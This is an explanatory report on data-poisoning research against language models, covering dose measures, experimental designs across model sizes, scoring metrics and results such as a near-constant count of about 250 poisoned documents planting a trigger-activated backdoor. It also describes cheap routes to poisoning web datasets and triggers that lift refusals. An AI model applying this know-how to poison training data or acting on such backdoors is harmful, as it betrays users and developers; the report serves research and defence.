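# Generalising small-scale poisoning experiments to larger language models: dataset size, epochs and model scale

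## What a poisoning experiment is and why most are run on small models

Data poisoning means adding or altering training samples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. In a poisoning experiment, researchers plant harmful samples in a training set, train a model on it and measure what the model has learned from them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous text collections, are exposed because their developers gather much of that text from the public web, where anybody can post. Most experiments, though, use models and datasets far smaller than those in commercial use, which raises the question of whether their results would hold for larger models.

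### How a language model is trained

A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and "model size" means how many of them there are. Pretraining trains the model to predict the next token over a huge and varied corpus. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for a particular task. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or agent. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset chosen for a purpose, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards wanted outputs and penalises unwanted ones. Attackers can target either stage. Post-training data often comes from many human contributors, some of whom could be hostile.

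Within a stage, the model takes its data in batches. For each batch, the training software compares the model's predictions with the correct answers and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Each update is called a gradient step. An epoch is one full pass through the training data. In an illustration from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, 1,000 examples in batches of 50 make 20 steps per epoch. Pretraining commonly runs for about one epoch, while fine-tuning often runs for several on a small dataset.

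### A harmless backdoor

Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, while some plants a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The attacker chooses the trigger, which can be a piece of text or some other feature of the input. Ordinary testing can easily miss a backdoor because the testers don't know the trigger and the model behaves normally without it.

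Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a harmless backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German when a prompt contains a trigger. They started from a copy of Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion parameters, saved halfway through its original pretraining, and resumed training with poisoned samples mixed in. They then measured the attack success rate, which is the share of prompts containing the trigger whose continuation switched to German. To check that only the trigger caused the switch, they also tested prompts without it, which should continue in English, and prompts containing a similar-looking string.

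Researchers like behaviours of this kind partly because they are easy to count and partly because they show up in a base model straight away. Anthropic, the AI company that ran this research with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, points out that many other backdoors, such as writing vulnerable code, can only be measured reliably after the model has been fine-tuned for the task. So the planted behaviour is usually simpler than the ones people worry about.

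### Poison count, poison rate and exposures

The amount of poison can mean at least three things. The poison count is the number of distinct poisoned samples in the training data. The poison rate is the share of the training data that is poisoned. The number of exposures is how many times in total the model trains on poisoned samples, which is the poison count times the number of epochs.

If 500 of the 50,000 samples in a fine-tuning set are poisoned, the poison count is 500 and the poisoning rate is 1%. Training for one epoch gives 500 exposures to poisoned samples and training for ten gives 5,000, but the count and rate are the same in both cases. Adding 50,000 clean samples, which the attacker has not touched, halves the rate to 0.5%. It doesn't change the count, or the exposures if the number of epochs stays the same.

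In real experiments, too, the same datasets can look like very different doses when compared by poisoning rate but the same dose when compared by number of exposures. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models for ten epochs on datasets that each held 5,000 poisoned samples, giving 50,000 exposures per run. The poisoning rate was 100% in one dataset and below 5% in another, which also held 100,000 clean samples.

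The poisoning rate is also ambiguous, because it can refer to samples or tokens. If poisoned documents are longer than average, 0.1% of documents is more than 0.1% of tokens. Pretraining studies usually use tokens and fine-tuning studies usually use samples, so comparing rates across papers requires checking which one each paper means.

### Why the models are small

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. To learn how a backdoor behaves in a model of that size, researchers would have to pay for a full pretraining run and then discard the model.

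How fast the cost rises follows from a rule about how much data a model of a given size should get. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and asked which mix of model size and data gives the best predictions for a fixed amount of computation. One of their three methods was to fit the model's final prediction error, or loss, with the formula

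L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model could avoid, the middle term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the last term is the penalty for having too little data. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget more of one means less of the other. Minimising the loss under that constraint gives a best ratio of tokens to parameters that varies with the budget C as C^((α−β)/(α+β)). As *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out, α and β turn out to be nearly equal in practice. The exponent is then close to zero, and the best ratio barely changes from small budgets to large ones.

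That ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their prediction with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Models trained at this ratio are now called Chinchilla-optimal, but the ratio is only a rule of thumb about training cost. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), earlier flagship models such as GPT-3 were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter, while developers now deliberately train some models on far more than 20, because a small model with a lot of training is cheap to run.

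When models are trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the computation for one run grows with the square of the model's size. Souly and colleagues' largest model had 13 billion parameters, about 22 times as many as their smallest, which had 600 million, so a single run took roughly 470 times as much computation. A 750-billion-parameter model trained on the same number of tokens per parameter would need over 3,000 times as much computation as the 13-billion-parameter model.

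Experimenters also need to train each condition more than once. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial values of the weights and the order of the samples, and two runs that differ only in their seed can end up with noticeably different backdoors. Experimenters therefore repeat each condition with several seeds and look at how much the results vary. Souly and colleagues had 24 combinations of model size, amount of data and poison count in their main pretraining experiment, and with three seeds for each they trained 72 models. Some designs also need an unpoisoned model to compare with each poisoned one, with the same architecture, data budget and training schedule. Hoffmann and colleagues remarked that it is typically feasible to train the largest models only once, which rules out even a second seed.

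Researchers can save compute by resuming training from a saved copy of a model, as in the German experiment, which replaces a full pretraining run with a few hundred gradient steps. Fine-tuning somebody else's finished model takes even less compute, and Clarke and colleagues did this with models of about 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither method reproduces the effect of a few poisoned documents scattered through months of a large model's pretraining. Outsiders cannot easily study production models either, since most developers publish little about their training data.

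### What 0.1% means in a larger corpus

This matters mainly because researchers disagree on how to scale the poison with the model. Earlier work on pretraining generally assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%. That is 12 million tokens in a corpus of 12 billion, and 15 billion in a corpus of 15 trillion. The table gives these amounts in documents of about 1,700 tokens, close to the average length of the poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' main experiment.

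| Corpus (tokens) | Chinchilla-optimal model (parameters) | 0.1% of the corpus (tokens) | Roughly, in documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 600 million | 12 million | 7,000 |
| 260 billion | 13 billion | 260 million | 150,000 |
| 15 trillion | 750 billion | 15 billion | 9 million |

One determined person could perhaps get 7,000 documents onto the web, but nine million would be far harder. If an attack needs a fixed share of the training data, it gets harder as corpora grow, and the largest models are the best protected. A larger corpus gives no such protection if the attack needs only a fixed number of samples. It may even make the attack easier, because it includes more pages that an attacker could edit or own, while the number of poisoned samples needed stays the same.

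Attackers can get some poison into training data collected from the web. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two well-known datasets of captioned images, because some of the web addresses they relied on had lapsed and were for sale. Wikipedia was also vulnerable, because anyone can edit it and it publishes snapshots for reuse on a predictable schedule. The researchers did not poison any public dataset. They searched two of the image datasets for signs that someone else had used the method and found none. They also warned the maintainers of all ten datasets they studied, six of which adopted integrity checks for downloaded files. In a simulation on their own machines, 1,000 poisoned images, a poison rate of 0.00025%, were enough to make a model misclassify a chosen picture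 60% of the time.

### Three possible answers, and three quantities that grow together

A poisoning effect can persist, grow or vanish when the model and its data get bigger. It would vanish if clean data dilutes the poison, which is the intuition behind the fixed percentage. It would persist if the model needs only a certain number of examples to learn the behaviour, and Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents sufficed at every size they tried. It could grow because larger models tend to learn from fewer examples. Clarke and colleagues also found that adding clean samples can strengthen a backdoor, provided that the clean samples resemble the poisoned ones but lack the trigger.

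Deciding between these answers is difficult because "larger scale" combines dataset size, training duration and model size. Dataset size is the amount of distinct data, while training duration is the number of gradient steps, or of tokens processed with repeats included. Under the Chinchilla ratio, going from 600 million to 13 billion parameters multiplies both the parameters and the training tokens by about 22. If the batch size stays the same, the number of gradient steps grows by the same factor. A change in the attack success rate could therefore come from any of the three. If the rate stays the same across model sizes, it could be because neither dilution by clean data nor the larger model's faster learning matters, or because dilution weakens the backdoor about as much as faster learning strengthens it.

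Fine-tuning experiments have a similar problem. Adding clean samples while keeping the number of epochs fixed also increases the number of training steps, so a stronger backdoor might be due more to the extra steps than to the extra data.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, give a measured example of how duration and model size get mixed up. They were not studying backdoors. They corrupted a share of the pretraining tokens and measured the general damage as the relative rise in perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text, on clean text kept out of training. The damage followed an approximate power law,

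Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where ε is the poison rate and Δ the relative rise in perplexity. The exponent a says how steeply the damage climbs as the rate goes up, and here C is simply a constant that sets its overall level. In a model of 774 million parameters, both numbers drifted steadily as training went on. Both also rose with model size when the researchers compared different models at a comparable point in training. Anyone who set a small model at the end of its training beside a large one partway through could easily put down to size a difference that training time had produced.

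## Designing a comparison across model sizes: what to hold fixed and what to measure

A researcher who compares poisoning across model sizes first has to decide how much poison each model gets. An identity limits the choice:

poison count = poison rate × corpus size

The number of poisoned samples equals the poisoning rate times the total number of samples in the corpus, and the same holds if both are counted in tokens. If every model trains on the same corpus, the count and the rate can both stay fixed. If the corpus grows with the model, as it does under the Chinchilla ratio, one of them has to change. Between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the corpus grows about 22-fold, so keeping the rate fixed requires about 22 times as many poisoned documents, while keeping the count fixed divides the rate by about 22.

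### Four designs

Halder and colleagues kept the poisoning rate fixed as the corpus grew. Their five models had between 135 million and 1.29 billion parameters and trained on 8.7 to 39.9 billion tokens, so at any given rate the largest model trained on about 4.6 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest. This design suits the study of an attacker who controls a constant share of the data. But if poisoning affects the larger model more, the cause could be its size or the additional poisoned tokens.

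Souly and colleagues fixed the number of poisoned documents at 250, which made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. This design suits an attacker who can write only a limited number of documents. If the attack works equally well at every model size, the result is still ambiguous, because greater dilution and faster learning in larger models could cancel out. To isolate the effect of dilution, they also trained their 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models on half and on double the usual amount of data, which changes the corpus without changing the model.

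Other researchers use one corpus for every model size. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models from 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, did the same with models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

The cheapest option is to fine-tune existing models. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples each. Between 0 and 2% of the examples were harmful, so each run included at most 100 harmful examples, or 500 exposures over five epochs. Each run took three to nine hours on at most four GPUs. However, existing models differ in much more than size. Pretraining data and safety training may vary between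 series, so the most reliable comparisons are between models of the same series.

| Design | Same for every size | Changes with size | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate, growing corpus | Poison rate | Poison count, corpus size, gradient steps | How an attacker with a constant share of the data fares as models grow | Whether model size or the extra poison causes a difference |
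| Fixed count, growing corpus | Poison count | Poison rate, corpus size, gradient steps | Whether a given number of documents still works when models and corpora grow together | Whether dilution is absent or faster learning makes up for it |
| One corpus for all sizes | Poison count, poison rate, corpus, gradient steps | Tokens per parameter | Whether models of different sizes respond differently to identical data | Whether size or relative amount of training causes a difference; what a larger corpus would do |
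| Fine-tuning ready-made models | Fine-tuning data, poison count, poison rate, epochs | Pretraining history, and often safety training | Whether larger finished models pick up a behaviour faster in fine-tuning | What happens to poison scattered through pretraining |

The one-corpus design trains every model on exactly the same text, but smaller models then get more training data relative to their size. A corpus of 100 billion tokens gives about 167 tokens per parameter for a model of 0.6 billion parameters, 59 for 1.7 billion and 25 for 4 billion. The smallest model gets more than eight times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, and the largest only slightly more than the optimal amount. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the 7-billion-parameter model got about 14 tokens per parameter, below the Chinchilla-optimal ratio. They saw no clear effect of size for most of their attacks and thought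 incomplete training might be the reason.

If a backdoor is stronger in the 4-billion-parameter model than in the 0.6-billion one, the cause might be the model's size or the fact that it is at an earlier stage of its training. Halder and colleagues found that the general damage from poison drifts during training, so it is reasonable to worry that the strength of a backdoor does too. Giving each model a corpus in proportion to its size removes this problem, but the experimenter must then choose whether to hold fixed the number of poisoned examples or their share of the corpus. Hu and colleagues added a few such runs, on 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens, but used only one seed for each. None of these designs isolates model size completely, so a result is more convincing if it appears in two designs with different weaknesses.

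Increasing the corpus size with model size doesn't guarantee a constant ratio of tokens to parameters. Halder and colleagues set their corpus sizes using a rule from an earlier scaling study, which gives larger models less data per parameter. By the figures they report, the ratio was about 64 tokens per parameter for their smallest model, 21 for the 774-million-parameter model and 31 for the largest.

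A similar but smaller question is whether to change the learning rate, which sets how far each gradient step moves the weights, with model size. Hu and colleagues used the same peak learning rate at all three sizes. Halder and colleagues halved theirs between the smallest model and the largest, following a published formula. Either choice is defensible, but readers need to know which one the researchers made because the learning rate affects how much poison an attack needs.

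### Documents or tokens

Whether the dose is counted in documents or tokens hardly matters within one study, provided the poisoned documents have the same average length at every model size. The choice can matter a great deal between studies. Souly and colleagues used 250 poisoned documents averaging 1,680 tokens, or 420,000 tokens in total. In one of their runs, Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.0005% of a 100-billion-token corpus, or about 500,000 tokens, spread over 2,500 documents of roughly 200 tokens each. Hu and colleagues' dose was about 20% larger in tokens but ten times as large in documents.

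Whether to count poison in documents or tokens depends on how the model learns the behaviour, which may vary between backdoors. If learning depends on how often the trigger and the behaviour appear together, a long document with one trigger has no more effect than a short one, so documents are the natural unit. If the behaviour is producing gibberish, every gibberish token is another example of what to produce, which is a reason to count tokens. Souly and colleagues suspect that the number of successive gradient steps that include poison also matters. Readers can work out most of these quantities if a paper gives the number of documents, their average length and the number of epochs.

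These two studies wouldn't be directly comparable even if their units matched, because one team tested base models for gibberish and the other tested post-trained agents for a specific command, which is probably harder to plant.

The poisoning rate can be defined as a share of the clean data or of the total data. Halder and colleagues set their poison budget as a fraction f of the clean tokens and added the poison on top, so the poison makes up f/(1 + f) of the total. The difference is negligible with a budget of 0.1%, but with a budget of 10% the poison is 9.1% of the total.

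### Scoring the behaviour

Perplexity is a convenient score for a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish. It is the exponential of the average prediction loss per token, so a perplexity of 100 means that a typical token had a probability of about 1%. Souly and colleagues had their models continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and measured how much the trigger raised perplexity on average. They treated an average rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, because a rise that large meant the text was noticeably degraded. Zhang and colleagues instead scored each answer individually, and counted it as gibberish, and so as a success, if its perplexity under a separate language model was above 100.

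A 50-point rise in perplexity is a sixfold increase if it goes from 10 to 60, but less than a threefold increase if it goes from 30 to 80. Larger models usually start with lower perplexity, so it is safer to compare sizes by the ratio of the two perplexities than by the difference between them. Using the same judge for every model also helps, because the same text then gets the same score whichever model produced it.

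For other behaviours, researchers usually report the attack success rate. This works well if success is easy to recognise and doesn't require much skill. Souly and colleagues chose the switch from English to German partly because a more capable model has no particular advantage at it. Harmful answers are harder to score. Bowen and colleagues used a grader model to score each answer from 0 to 1, based on whether it was a refusal and how specific and convincing it was. A large model could score higher than a small one because it writes better answers, even if fine-tuning had made both equally willing to help. Bowen and colleagues subtracted each model's pre-fine-tuning score, but this doesn't remove the bias, because a model that refuses everything scores close to zero whatever its abilities.

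The bias can also hide a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues tried to plant a trigger that would make a model comply with harmful requests. Their safety classifier found no consistent increase in unsafe answers, but the trigger drastically changed the models' behaviour and often turned their answers into nonsense. The researchers thought the models might not be capable enough to carry out the planted behaviour. Someone who looked only at the success rate would conclude that the models had learned nothing.

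### Near-miss triggers and unpoisoned controls

Of two models with the same attack success rate, one might respond only to the exact trigger and the other to any odd-looking string. Testing with near-miss triggers, which resemble the real one, can tell them apart. When Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia, its behaviour on ordinary prompts didn't change, but it became somewhat more likely to switch to German on a near-miss. Hu and colleagues replaced the trigger with a harmless identifier in otherwise identical prompts, and after post-training their models produced the planted command in at most 0.06% of answers.

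Researchers also need an unpoisoned model of each size that has gone through the same training, because otherwise they may attribute the effects of training to the poison. In one of Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, the original Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters answered 95% of a set of easy science questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 75% after fine-tuning on 1,000 samples, 100 of them poisoned, but it fell to 50% after fine-tuning on 1,000 samples without any poison. The drop therefore came from the fine-tuning, and the poisoned model kept more of its ability than the unpoisoned one, possibly because its training data was more varied.

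The unpoisoned models should also get the triggered prompts, in case an unusual string alone disturbs a model that never saw it in training. Hu and colleagues ran this check with one unpoisoned model per size, and none of the three produced the planted command.

### Seeds

Differences between seeds can be larger than differences between sizes. In the configuration that worked best for Hu and colleagues, the three runs at 1.7 billion parameters ended with success rates from 24% to 84%, and those at 0.6 billion ranged from 0.5% to 31%. These ranges overlap, so someone who trained only one model of each size could have found the smaller one more vulnerable.

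The experiment needs more trained models, although training is the expensive part, because more test prompts won't reduce the 60-point spread between runs. If the true success rate is 50%, testing on 1,000 prompts already gives a standard error of only √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points.

Using the same seed at every model size doesn't create matched pairs. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that the starting weights generated from one seed have no meaningful relation to each other across model sizes.

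### What Pass@k does to a trend

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can give the planted behaviour in one answer and not in the next. Researchers can report the share of all answers that show it, or Pass@k, the share of prompts for which at least one of k answers shows it. Hu and colleagues report both, but their headline figures are Pass@32. They argue that a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

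That is a good reason to use Pass@k for judging risk. For judging a trend across sizes it causes problems, because it stretches small rates and compresses large ones. If each answer shows the behaviour with probability p, independently of the others, then

Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Per-answer rate | Pass@32, if answers are independent |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 15% |
| 2% | 48% |
| 8% | 93% |
| 32% | over 99.9% |

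Each row has four times the per-answer rate of the one above. If the rows were four model sizes, the effect would seem to accelerate on the per-answer measure, with gains of 1.5, 6 and 24 percentage points. On Pass@32, the same models and answers would seem to show the effect rising steeply and then levelling off, with gains of about 33, 45 and 7 points.

Real answers aren't independent, because some prompts trigger a backdoor much more readily than others. In one of Hu and colleagues' runs, 3.96% of answers contained the planted command. The formula would give a Pass@32 of about 73%, but the measured figure was 20%. Roughly these numbers would result if, for example, a fifth of the prompts triggered the command in about a fifth of their answers and the other prompts never triggered it. For the same average rate, differences between prompts always make Pass@k lower than the formula's value.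 Researchers therefore can't calculate one measure from the other, and need to publish both. If the differences between prompts change with model size, Pass@k and the per-answer rate could rank two sizes differently.

### Floors, ceilings and thresholds

A success rate can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a dose of poison that is far too small or far too large makes all models look alike. When Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the corpus to make models produce gibberish, the attack worked on up to 100% of prompts, and cutting the dose to 0.01% gave similar results at every model size. Because success was close to 100% at both doses, the results might not have shown it if one model size needed three times as much poison as another.

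A model that shows no planted behaviour on 1,000 independent prompts could still have a true rate as high as about 0.3%, using the standard approximation of 3/n for a 95% upper limit. Two models that both score zero could easily have true rates below that limit that differ by a factor of ten.

Souly and colleagues' main result has a milder form of this problem. The attack failed with 100 documents and succeeded with 250 at every model size. Alone, these end-of-training results place the necessary dose between 100 and 250 documents, so one model size could need twice as many as another and the results would not show it. The researchers also tracked the backdoor during training, as each model was trained on more poisoned documents. The curves for different sizes were similar, especially with 500 documents, which is better evidence that the necessary doses are close.

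Thresholds can also make a gradual change look sudden. This argument became well known in a debate over "emergent abilities", skills that seem to appear abruptly at a certain model size. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric. They wrote that nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce apparent emergence, while linear or continuous ones show smooth, predictable change (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025).

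*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) has a minimal example. Suppose a model's underlying score z rises slowly with its scale s:

z = a log s + b

A test returns 1 if z is above a threshold τ and 0 otherwise. The result jumps from 0 to 1 when log s reaches (τ − b)/a, even though z changes gradually. In a poisoning experiment with a threshold of 50, a perplexity rise of 48 would count as a failure and a rise of 52 as a success.

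Later studies suggest that the choice of metric explains only some of the jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice benchmarks with continuous measures, such as the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. Performance still rose sharply only after the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once.

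Zhao and colleagues trained small models on an addition task, using hundreds of seeds, and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. As the models grew, the share of successful runs generally rose gradually, but the most common outcome flipped quite suddenly from failure to success. Someone who trained one model per size would therefore probably see a jump. The two groups remained when the researchers switched to a continuous measure of loss. In a second experiment they randomised the last layer of existing language models and retrained each model 80 times. The runs with the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups on a multiple-choice test, while those with the 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored around chance or better.

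These studies are about ordinary abilities, so it is only a guess that backdoors behave the same way, though the wide range between Hu and colleagues' seeds would fit. If they do, an average success rate of 50% could mean that the backdoor works half the time in every run, or that it works every time in half of the runs and never in the others. Three seeds are often too few to distinguish these cases, because even if each run has an even chance of learning the backdoor, all three will have the same outcome a quarter of the time. Reporting every run separately is more informative than giving an average.

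It also helps to record a continuous measure alongside the success rate, such as the probability the model assigns to the planted behaviour with and without the trigger. When Zhang and colleagues tried to make models favour one product or claim over another, they compared the probabilities of two opposite answers and counted the attack as successful if the planted one was more likely. The ratio of the two probabilities would have shown how close the failed attacks came to succeeding.

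### A minimum design

Most of these problems are easier to manage if researchers compare doses instead of success rates. For each model size, they train models with several amounts of poison, plot the success rate against the dose, and find the dose that gives 50% success. They then compare that dose across sizes. A 50% success rate is as far as possible from both the floor and the ceiling, and a small change in dose usually has a visible effect there. The comparison also depends less on the shape of the metric. Pass@32 may distort the success rate, but if it does so in the same way at every size, researchers are still comparing models at the same level of success. They have to state which metric they used, because 50% on Pass@32 corresponds to a per-answer rate of only about 2.1% if answers are independent.

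If the corpus grows with the model, the 50% dose also gives a direct test of count against rate. Write the relationship as

D50 ∝ T^β

where D50 is the number of poisoned documents needed for 50% success and T is the number of tokens in the corpus. If β is 0, a fixed count is enough at every scale. If β is 1, the attacker needs a fixed share of the data. Suppose a 600-million-parameter model needs 150 documents. For a 13-billion-parameter model with 22 times the data, a fixed count predicts 150 documents again and a fixed rate predicts about 3,300. If the experiment finds 300, β is log 2 / log 22, or about 0.22, which is much closer to a fixed count. The exponent still combines the effects of model size and corpus size. To separate them, researchers would have to train at least one of the smaller models on corpora of different sizes.

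Souly and colleagues did something similar for dataset size when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German. They used datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 samples and looked for the number of poisoned samples needed to push the success rate above 80%. That number was between 50 and 90 for all three datasets. They repeated some of the runs in the middle of the curve more often because results varied most there.

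A reasonable minimum is five doses at each size, each about double the one before, with three seeds per dose. A pilot on the smallest model can show roughly where the curve rises, although the range may have to move for larger models. Ideally the lowest dose almost never works, the highest nearly always does and at least two fall in between. With four model sizes this comes to 60 poisoned models, plus 12 unpoisoned ones if each size gets three, for a total of 72, as many as Souly and colleagues trained for their main experiment. If a model doesn't reach 50% even at the highest dose, the right entry for it is "more than" that dose, since leaving it out would make the sizes look more alike than they are.

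## Testing whether the number or the share of poisoned samples drives the effect

To find out whether the number or the share of poisoned samples matters, researchers have to change the amount of clean data while keeping the amount of poison the same. Earlier pretraining studies didn't do this. Zhang and colleagues used a single corpus size, so raising the poison rate raised the poison count by the same factor. For a Chinchilla-optimal model with 13 billion parameters, the 0.1% poison rate they assumed would mean about 600 times as many poisoned tokens as Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor in a model of that size.

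### Pretraining from scratch

In their main experiment, Souly and colleagues trained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Some models in the two smallest sizes trained on half or double the usual amount of data. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger, and measured the rise in perplexity regularly during training and at the end.

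The attack failed in every configuration with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250. With 250, perplexity had risen by an average of over 200 at the end of training, above the researchers' success threshold of 50. The last three columns of the table are approximate readings from charts that Anthropic published for the 250-document runs.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Training completed when the backdoor appeared | Poisoned documents seen by then | Rise in perplexity late in training |
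|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 75% | 190 | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 45% | 110 | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 55–60% | 140–150 | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 55–60% | 140–150 | 400–500 |

The smallest model learned the backdoor last, although its share of poisoned documents was 22 times that of the largest model. If the share decided the outcome, it should have learned first. The largest model learned the backdoor even though its training data contained only about one poisoned document per billion tokens.

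The failed attacks are also evidence against the idea that an attack needs to poison a fixed share of the training data. In the smallest corpus, which had 6 billion tokens, an attack with 100 poisoned documents failed, although they made up about 0.0028% of the text. An attack with 250 documents succeeded in the largest corpus, even though their share of the text was only one-seventeenth as large.

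With 500 documents, the curves for the four model sizes were closer together. Perplexity began to rise after 20–25% of training, when each model had seen 100 to 125 poisoned documents. Doubling the number of documents made the backdoor appear earlier in training, but after the models had seen a broadly similar number of poisoned documents. This also explains why 100 documents failed, since those runs ended just before the others began to learn the backdoor.

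Model size and corpus size increase together in the table, so the extra runs, which keep model size fixed and halve or double the data, are a cleaner test of dilution. The 600-million-parameter model learned the backdoor after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents whether it trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens, although the largest corpus had four times as much clean text between poisoned documents as the smallest. The 2-billion-parameter model learned it after roughly 100 to 200 documents, whether it trained on 20, 40 or 80 billion tokens.

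These runs rule out a fixed share, but not a small effect of dilution. Suppose four times as much clean data raised the number of poisoned documents needed by a quarter, which would be hard to see in curves this noisy. If the trend continued, 22 times as much data would raise the number by a factor of about 1.6. That increase could go unnoticed if larger models also learned slightly faster. "Near-constant", the term in the paper's title, is therefore more accurate than "constant".

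### Varying the poison rate 50-fold

Gibberish is an unusual behaviour to plant in a model because it is a complete breakdown of normal output. In their second pretraining experiment, Souly and colleagues therefore planted a switch from English to German, which changes the output in a specific way but leaves it coherent. They resumed Pythia's training for 300 gradient steps, at poison rates from 0.1% to 5%.

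Each training step used 1,024 samples. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the model trained on about 51 poisoned samples per step and reached 300 after six steps. At 0.1%, it trained on about one per step and took nearly the whole run to reach 300. All runs had the same length, so those with lower rates also had fewer poisoned samples in total. To separate the effect of the number of poisoned samples from that of their share, the researchers compared saved copies of the models that had trained on the same number of poisoned samples but different amounts of clean data. These copies had similar attack success rates.

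The success rate depended somewhat on the share of poisoned samples in each poisoned batch. How much clean data the model had been trained on before the poisoning made little difference. When the researchers started from copies of the model saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, with the same learning rate, all three reached a high success rate after about four fully poisoned batches.

### Fine-tuning with 100 times as much clean data

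In fine-tuning, the researchers could vary the amount of clean data much more. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Each run lasted one epoch, so the model trained on each poisoned sample once. They increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples and ran five experiments for each combination of clean and poisoned sample counts. The attack's success rate depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned samples. The models still refused nearly all harmful requests without the trigger.

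Most of the clean data in this experiment was ordinary instructions and answers, and this part grew to 100,000 samples. The rest was harmful requests without the trigger, each paired with a refusal, and always as numerous as the poisoned samples. The experiment shows that unrelated clean data hardly weakens the backdoor. It can't show how many poisoned samples the attack would need without the matching refusals, which might matter because Clarke and colleagues found that contrasting clean samples can strengthen a backdoor.

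Souly and colleagues repeated the test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its fine-tuning service. The amount of clean data again made little difference, but the attack needed more poisoned samples to succeed than it did on Llama. The researchers couldn't identify the reason, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning method. The model's size, the learning rate or the fine-tuning method could be responsible.

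When GPT-3.5 Turbo was taught to switch to German, 80% success took 50 to 90 poisoned samples in both the smallest dataset (1,000 samples) and the largest (100,000). Those poisoned samples made up 5–9% of the smallest dataset but only 0.05–0.09% of the largest. If the attack had needed a fixed share of 5%, the largest dataset would have required 5,000 poisoned samples.

The result also limits how fast the number of poisoned samples needed could grow with dataset size. In the worst case, the smallest dataset needed 50 samples and the largest 90, a 1.8-fold increase for 100 times as much data. If the number grows as a power of dataset size, the exponent would be log 1.8 / log 100, or about 0.13, close to the exponent of 0 that a fixed number would give.

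### The fitted equations

In an appendix, Souly and colleagues tried to summarise these relationships in formulas. They used symbolic regression, in which a program tries out many combinations of mathematical operations and looks for a simple formula that fits the data. For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, the program found

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

where n is the total number of samples in the dataset and β is the number of poisoned ones. (In the formulas earlier in this report, β was an exponent.)

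The formula is easier to understand after taking logarithms:

−ln(success rate) = 0.9^β × ln(n/2)

The left side is zero when the attack always works and grows as the attack becomes less successful. With no poisoned samples it equals ln(n/2), and each additional poisoned sample reduces it by 10%. The starting value grows only logarithmically with the size of the dataset.

To find how many poisoned samples give a success rate s, solve for β:

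β = ln[ln(n/2) / ln(1/s)] / ln(1/0.9)

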